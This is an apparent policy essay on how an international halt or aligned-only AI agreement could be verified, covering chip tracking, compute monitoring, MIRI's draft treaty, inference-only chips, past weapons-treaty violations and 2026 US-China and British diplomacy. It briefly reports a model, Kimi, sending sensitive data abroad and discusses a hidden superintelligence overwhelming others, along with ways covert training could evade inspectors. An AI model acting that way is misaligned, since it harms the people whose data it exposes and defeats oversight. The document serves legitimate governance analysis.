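The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s and one project controlled them all, it could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days, but they would probably belong to many owners who could not combine them. As Scher and colleagues argue in MIRI's draft treaty, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

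Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's computing power and could equip 66 projects like the one in the example. The Chinese government could find and declare many of these chips if it meant to keep an agreement, but if it meant to cheat, it would have a large stock of chips that American sales records place elsewhere.

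### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the owners use them for training or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Data centres spend much of their time on inference, and an agreement that limits training would usually permit it.

To detect secret training runs, inspectors could have each data centre list every job its chips have done, then check that the jobs explain nearly all the available time. These checks have to be very accurate. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 73 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors can't explain 5% of them, the missing time is enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft.

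Inspectors could check the list by repeating a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. They would need a computing centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, argues that perfect checks are unnecessary. Several imperfect methods may be enough, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if any one of them exposes it. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 78%. A government that expected to gain a decisive lead might still accept those odds.

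Another method makes large training runs impractical by limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow connections to everything else. Suppose groups training a model together must exchange 2 bytes for each of its trillion parameters. Over a link limited to 1 megabyte a second, one exchange would take 23 days. If the same chips produced 100,000 tokens of text a second for customers, at about 4 bytes each, they would use less than half the link's capacity.

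Engineers could also build monitoring into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. In a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, a secure processor checks the work of the AI chip beside it. Both sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence.

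People may notice what these devices miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code but not change anything. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for detecting many kinds of violation. But a whistleblower in a dictatorship risks much more than losing a job, and inspectors inside known companies cannot watch a laboratory they don't know exists.

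| Mechanism | What it could reveal or prevent | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Satellite surveillance | Large undeclared sites | Ready, but reliable only above about 10 MW |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Ready, with strong precedents |
| Limits on data flow | Large training runs across groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
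| Repeating declared jobs | False records | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| FlexHEG | Forbidden uses of a chip | One version needed up to two years' work in 2024 |
| Licences built into chips | Unauthorised use | Needs research to resist a state that holds the chip |

These ratings assume that governments really want the system to work. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. They still thought verification was probably feasible at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology.

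### MIRI's draft treaty

An enforceable halt might resemble the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's summary adds a limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

The draft would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no home computers. At the speed in the earlier example, a cluster of that size would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, six months to perform 10^23 and about five years to perform 10^24. One small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the main training limit only very slowly, but it could break the lower limits much sooner.

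The treaty text in *Article VII*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require an owner to switch off a group of chips if inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing. Inspectors can reliably check that a chip has no power. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that switching chips off would end the income from inference and make restraint significantly more costly. A government would have a stronger reason to leave the agreement as a result.

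The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is needed to keep the limits on computing effective. *Article VIII* would restrict research into better methods for making frontier models, training across scattered computers, training on consumer hardware and improvements in AI chips, among other things. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

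An AI could do some of this research instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if a model can do such research, inspectors must make sure nobody uses it for that. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They think a few years of work could probably achieve this for current systems, but that it may be as hard as alignment itself for future ones.

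Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, while members would get benefits such as security and access to AI for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

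If a country started building superintelligence, treaty members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. A secret project in one of the leading states would be harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders could therefore restart the race over a suspicion that turned out to be false.

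The treaty would leave existing chips in use, so a state that openly abandoned it might build a forbidden system before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues say that if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the less drastic plan because it would preserve the benefits of existing AI.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

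In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed another way to keep those benefits. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. The old chips would be gradually retired, and companies could keep selling access to finished models. The pause might last ten years.

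The design depends on the fact that inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged, while training requires chips to repeatedly calculate changes to them and store the new values. An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, a co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that such chips could also be limited to running models that had passed safety standards.

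A Toronto company, Taalas, already makes a chip, the HC1, with one small Meta model permanently etched into it. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had independently published a test when AI Central's *Hardwired* reported those figures. Small add-ons can adjust the model's behaviour, but its parameters are fixed, so the chip becomes obsolete when a better model arrives. This makes it a poor investment today, though a pause on new frontier models would remove much of that disadvantage.

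The hardwired pause would make cheating harder over time, because the chips a covert project needed would become old and scarce. In the Mint article, Fithian, Holliday and a third author write that going beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else.

His argument is strongest at the start of the pause, when a forbidden system would still need that many chips. But that is also when the most training chips would still be in use and inspectors would know least about where they were. The three authors admit that the pause might fail without a complete enough count. They also warn that the companies owning the approved models could become privileged monopolists.

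A chip that can run AI models but not train them does not limit what a finished model does. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the general point that once a dangerous system exists, controls on training matter less than controls on inference. A pause enforced through such chips would therefore have to begin before anyone had trained a dangerous system.

### When training becomes cheaper

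Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The table applies that rate to the covert project with 10,000 H100s, assuming that training still takes 290 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,333 | 4.7 MW |
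| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,111 | 1.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 123 | 0.2 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 41 | 0.06 MW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 14 | 0.02 MW |

After one year, the site is too small for satellites to find reliably. After a little over four years, the training run falls below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. After six years, the run needs only 14 chips, which the owner could keep outside a monitored site. To give the same protection after five years, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

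A project that kept all 10,000 chips could instead finish sooner. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it in any given month, they have a 63% chance of catching it during a 290-day run. After one year of progress, the same run takes 97 days, and the chance of catching it falls to about 28%.

At this rate, a ten-year pause would be very hard to enforce. By the end, training would need about 59,000 times less computing power, so two chips could do a job that had needed 100,000. The proposal for a hardwired pause acknowledges that the pause's length depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A halt should slow that progress, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, and MIRI's restrictions on research would slow it further.

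Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A breakthrough might help a covert project before the parties knew they had to lower their limits.

### Scattered chips and stolen models

A project could spread its chips across many sites. If it could link 100 clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to fall outside MIRI's rule on monitored sites, it could perform 10^24 operations in about 18 days. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The clusters would lose some speed waiting for data from one another, but better methods are reducing that loss. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind technique that lets training across distant sites use about a hundredth of the network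 capacity. In the earlier example of a restricted link, that would cut each exchange from 23 days to under six hours.

Inspectors may still notice a large job split into smaller ones. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to recognise customers who split their work to avoid regulation. That would help against a company that rents its chips, but a state that owned its chips and network could do without a provider. This is a reason to track every chip from the factory, and for MIRI to include research on distributed training among its restrictions.

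Stolen or freely released models are also hard to contain. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so it fits on a small disk. Once copies are in circulation, nobody can recall them, and their owners can remove the safety training, as *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out. MIRI's lower limit on post-training addresses part of this danger, but 16 H100s could reach that limit in six months, and an already dangerous model would need no further training. Good security at the laboratories that hold such models could matter as much as treaty inspections.

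### Secrecy and the time to respond

Inspectors may see things that a government has good reason to hide. Chips that run a chatbot may also be used to analyse satellite photographs or plan military operations, and a list of every job they do would interest foreign intelligence agencies. Rivals could use a list of data centres to choose targets in a war.

Technical methods could reduce this exposure. An inspector could check the power supply and limit the network connections without reading any data. Confidential computing could show which model produced an answer. It uses a protected part of the chip to prove what program is running without revealing the contents. Nvidia already offers it on its H100 and B200 chips, but the major AI services do not yet provide it to their users. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that they could do so within two or three years if a regulator required it.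 A state that owned the chips could attack this protection in ways an ordinary customer could not, so a suspicious rival would probably still want inspectors inside the building.

Even when inspectors discover a violation, the other side needs time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models a pause in which a country six months behind secretly resumes development. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months, so if it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader must then monitor more closely to deter cheating, and closer monitoring costs more.

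In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions about how countries value the outcomes. The monitoring cost excludes the harm to national security from inspections by a rival.

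Even the longest of these periods is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. A hardwired pause should slow Gan's clock, because countries would stop adding chips that can train new models, but the clock would still run if algorithms kept improving.

### Why an aligned-only agreement is harder to police than a halt

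Inspectors enforcing a halt would only have to find a large training run, since the run itself would be a violation. If they found 100,000 chips training a new model under an aligned-only agreement, they would also have to establish that the model would be unaligned, and no existing test can reliably show this for a superintelligence.

The parties could make secret runs easier to detect by allowing large runs only at a few jointly inspected sites, as Plan A would. Any large run elsewhere would then be illegal, whatever it produced. But a developer could still hide a forbidden run inside a permitted site. If a country had a million H100s lawfully training aligned systems, 5% of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The building, electricity bill and staff would look normal, so inspectors would have to rely on close accounting of every computing job.

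Covert projects would also keep getting what they need under aligned-only rules. Factories would go on making chips that can train models, and the parties could not switch to inference-only chips. Researchers would go on improving algorithms, and the improvements would spread. In Gan's model, the lagging country initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge leaked from the leader. If the leader stops, this help fades as the gap closes, but a leader that kept advancing would always provide something new to copy. The leader's aligned systems would also be worth stealing, because a thief could retrain them for other purposes.

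A defender of aligned-only rules could answer that an undetected project would matter less than it would under a halt. During a halt, a secret project only has to surpass systems that are no longer improving. Under an aligned-only agreement, lawful projects keep advancing, and their systems might help find or contain a hidden rival. A government allowed to build superintelligence openly also has less reason to build it in secret.

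This is a good answer if aligned systems take little extra work to develop. But suppose that safety work slows the lawful projects so that they double their capability every eight months, while a covert project that skips this work doubles its capability every six. If the covert project starts at half their capability, it catches up in two years.

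## Have states kept comparable promises to one another?

Governments have often promised each other not to build something dangerous. The closest precedents for an aligned-only agreement are treaties on biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, because medicine, power stations and factories use much of the same technology. Several governments that signed these treaties broke them, in two cases for a decade or more before outsiders found out.

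### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. They could keep small amounts for medicine and defence, so a laboratory's compliance depended largely on what its work was for. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

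Shortly before the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. It was part of a military programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. In 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

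The West learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for 14 years. Secrecy also misled Soviet officials. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, believed the United States was cheating too until he toured its former weapons sites in December 1991. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Inspections might have reassured some Soviet officials as well as exposing others.

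### Iraq and North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At first, the inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that each state had declared.

Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the declared fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked towards a bomb in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991 and had to let them go wherever they wanted. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that allow inspectors to visit undeclared places and test them for traces of nuclear material, but states can choose whether to accept these rules.

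Iraq secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it had lied so often that it could not convince other governments the weapons were gone. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded to remove stockpiles that no longer existed. An agreement to build only aligned AI could lead to the same kind of mistake, because a government that had once hidden an AI project would find it very hard to prove that it had stopped.

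In North Korea, the inspectors detected cheating quickly once they were let in. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not allow inspections until 1992. Within months, the inspectors had analysed samples and worked out that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994, it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors first caught it cheating. Other governments knew about the cheating but were not willing to risk a war to stop it.

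### Syria's incomplete declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. International investigators concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in April 2017 at Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed extending the investigators' mandate. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW, which oversees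 the convention, estimated that the programme might have involved more than 100 sites, far more than he had declared.

The convention still removed most of the chemical weapons Syria had declared. Worldwide, members destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023.

### Ozone and edited embryos

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every country eventually joined, and they eliminated about 99% of the banned substances. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not yet joined.

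Some manufacturers cheated anyway. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the violation from abroad, without access to factories or state secrets, because CFCs drift across borders. They could not use air samples to detect secret AI training in the same way.

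The biophysicist He Jiankui broke a promise that other scientists had made. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also prohibited it. From March 2017, He recruited eight couples and edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project in November 2018 after finding documents in a register of clinical trials, and He announced that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

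Several foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and some urged him to stop, but none alerted the public. His case therefore supports giving AI researchers a safe and obvious place to report what they know. It is a weaker guide to how many people could build a superintelligence, because he needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why states seldom agree to avoid arms races, even though both sides would usually gain from doing so. Arms races are expensive and often leave the rivals about as strong relative to each other as before. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival how to attack.

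An inspector who counts a country's missiles also learns where they are. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leaders, whose long-range forces were much weaker than they pretended, refused and called the plan espionage. Both sides later had satellites that could take the photographs without permission, and their 1972 agreement on missiles relied on those satellites.

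Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors, because American intelligence used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

An example with invented numbers shows how this trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose an arms race leaves each state 10 units worse off. A state that cheats loses 20 if inspectors catch it and wins a prize if they don't. The table gives the expected value of cheating when the prize is 20 and when it is 60.

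| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of cheating, prize of 20 | Value of cheating, prize of 60 | Security lost by an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | +8 | +36 | 2 |
| Visits to declared sites | 60% | −4 | +12 | 8 |
| Access to everything | 90% | −16 | −12 | 25 |

When the prize is 20, visits to declared sites are enough to deter cheating. An honest state loses 8 by allowing them, less than the 10 it would lose in an arms race, so both states can sign. When the prize is 60, only full access deters cheating. An honest state would lose 25 by granting it, so it would rather race.

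Superintelligence may be an example of the larger prize. Testing it for alignment could also require giving inspectors access to its parameters, which would reveal more that a rival could use than counting chips would. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that states would accept a limit on computing more readily than an agreement to build only aligned AI.

States could still agree if technical methods let inspectors check a system without exposing it. In the example, states would accept full access if an honest state lost less than 10 by granting it, or if they expected to lose 30 from a race, perhaps because the race might end in catastrophe. Governments that fear superintelligence more should therefore be willing to reveal more.

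In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. AI fits this description unusually well, so inspectors trying to rule out a military project would have to examine much of the civilian economy too.

### Two readings of the record

A pessimist can point out that at least one signatory cheated on each of the three weapons treaties, and that the worst violations lasted longest where inspectors had the least access. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was exposed only when a defector revealed it, and Iraq's violations came to light only after it lost the Gulf War. North Korea was caught promptly but still built a bomb.

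An optimist can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963, five years before it opened for signature, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Five are the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Of the more than 180 states that joined without nuclear weapons, North Korea is the only one that has them now.

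The treaty is only one reason more states did not build nuclear weapons. American alliances gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and many other countries could not have afforded one or had no use for it. But Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that joining the treaty made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for uninterested states being more likely to join. The need for secrecy also slows states that cheat. Iraq still had no bomb after ten years of covert work, partly because it had to hide its equipment purchases and projects.

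Both readings are right about the past, but they are based on different measures of success. One failure among more than 180 members is an excellent result if the aim is to limit how many states have a weapon, but an alarming one if a single violation could be disastrous for everyone.

### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors could miss small violations of New START, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 2010, without much harm. It allowed the United States and Russia to deploy 1,550 long-range warheads each, so fifty secret ones would have increased one side's force by about 3% and left the other side able to retaliate. But one hidden superintelligence might overwhelm everyone else, unless systems built under the AI agreement could contain it.

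Delays also matter more with AI. The Soviet Union hid its programme for 14 years and Iraq for about ten, whereas the leading AI developers are often only months apart. Inspectors who took even two years to find a secret AI project might be too late. Judging by North Korea's case, governments might then need more years to decide what to do.

A promise to give up superintelligence would be harder to keep than some earlier promises because states would lose more by keeping it. States could give up nerve gas without losing anything that their citizens used, and the Montreal Protocol's members had substitutes for CFCs. Nothing else would replace the medical advances that people hope superintelligence will bring. This favours an aligned-only agreement over a ban, since it leaves those benefits within reach. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer by promising its members peaceful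 nuclear technology. But a state can use a permitted activity as cover for a forbidden one, as North Korea did when it made plutonium for weapons in a reactor that it described as part of an energy programme.

AI might be easier to control by treaty in one respect, because an unaligned superintelligence would threaten its owner. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that governments that understood this would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, since nobody would win a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless state might build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are far too optimistic, but they argue that other states should be ready to use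 force against a government that believed them. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

Their argument works better for a ban than for an aligned-only agreement. Once inspectors had approved some superintelligences, a government could reasonably believe that building one was not always suicidal, and might convince itself that its own secret project was safe too. Danger to one's own side also does not always deter a government. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak killed its own citizens, although that danger was tiny compared with human extinction. A coalition that used force against the United States or China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, would take a far greater risk than the United States took when it attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons.

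### What the United States and China have agreed

So far, Washington and Beijing have promised each other much less than any of these treaties required. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House announced the agreement. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held a first session that month, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

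*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the US-China talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by terrorists or other non-state groups for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent thought Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their country's freely available models were until one, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. On 10 November, he said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help an aligned-only agreement, but exchanging them is much easier than letting a rival use them on your own models.

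The channel will work only if each government is willing to report its own accidents. The Soviet officials who blamed bad meat for the Sverdlovsk deaths would have been very unlikely to tell Washington the true cause. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said these limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree to, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

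Trump and Xi reached an understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced it the next day, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in November 2024, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding, according to TechRadar. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, but it gave its members a text they could accuse each other of breaking.

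Neither government has offered to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He has argued that slowing down would help China catch up, as Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports, and at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent calls American policy "safe acceleration", though when Axios asked him about executives who fear losing control of their models, he said they should slow down.

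China's position is less clear, because the most direct statement that it does not want to slow down comes from Trump. Xi has called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control. A foreign ministry spokesman also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A government could support all of this while building AI as fast as it can.

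The two countries also continue to compete over chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and that two Chinese ministries objected. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days from their fourth meeting that year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their armed forces had still not finished an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had revealed in September, and that disagreements within the American administration had slowed the work.

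### Britain's proposed compact

Britain will pursue its Manchester Compact when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four principles:

- AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
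- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The first principle resembles a promise to build only aligned AI, but it also requires human control. Like that promise, it sets no limit on capability. It also does not define "we".

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, but leaders are not due to agree the compact until the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham admits that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times. The G20 works by consensus, so the compact would need support from both the United States and China. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would also rely on each member to carry it out.

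Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The American institute for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain has offered other countries its institute's help, which could make up for some of this difference. But its published principles cover checks on developers and do not give any state a right to inspect another's secret government laboratories, where a successor to Biopreparat would probably be.
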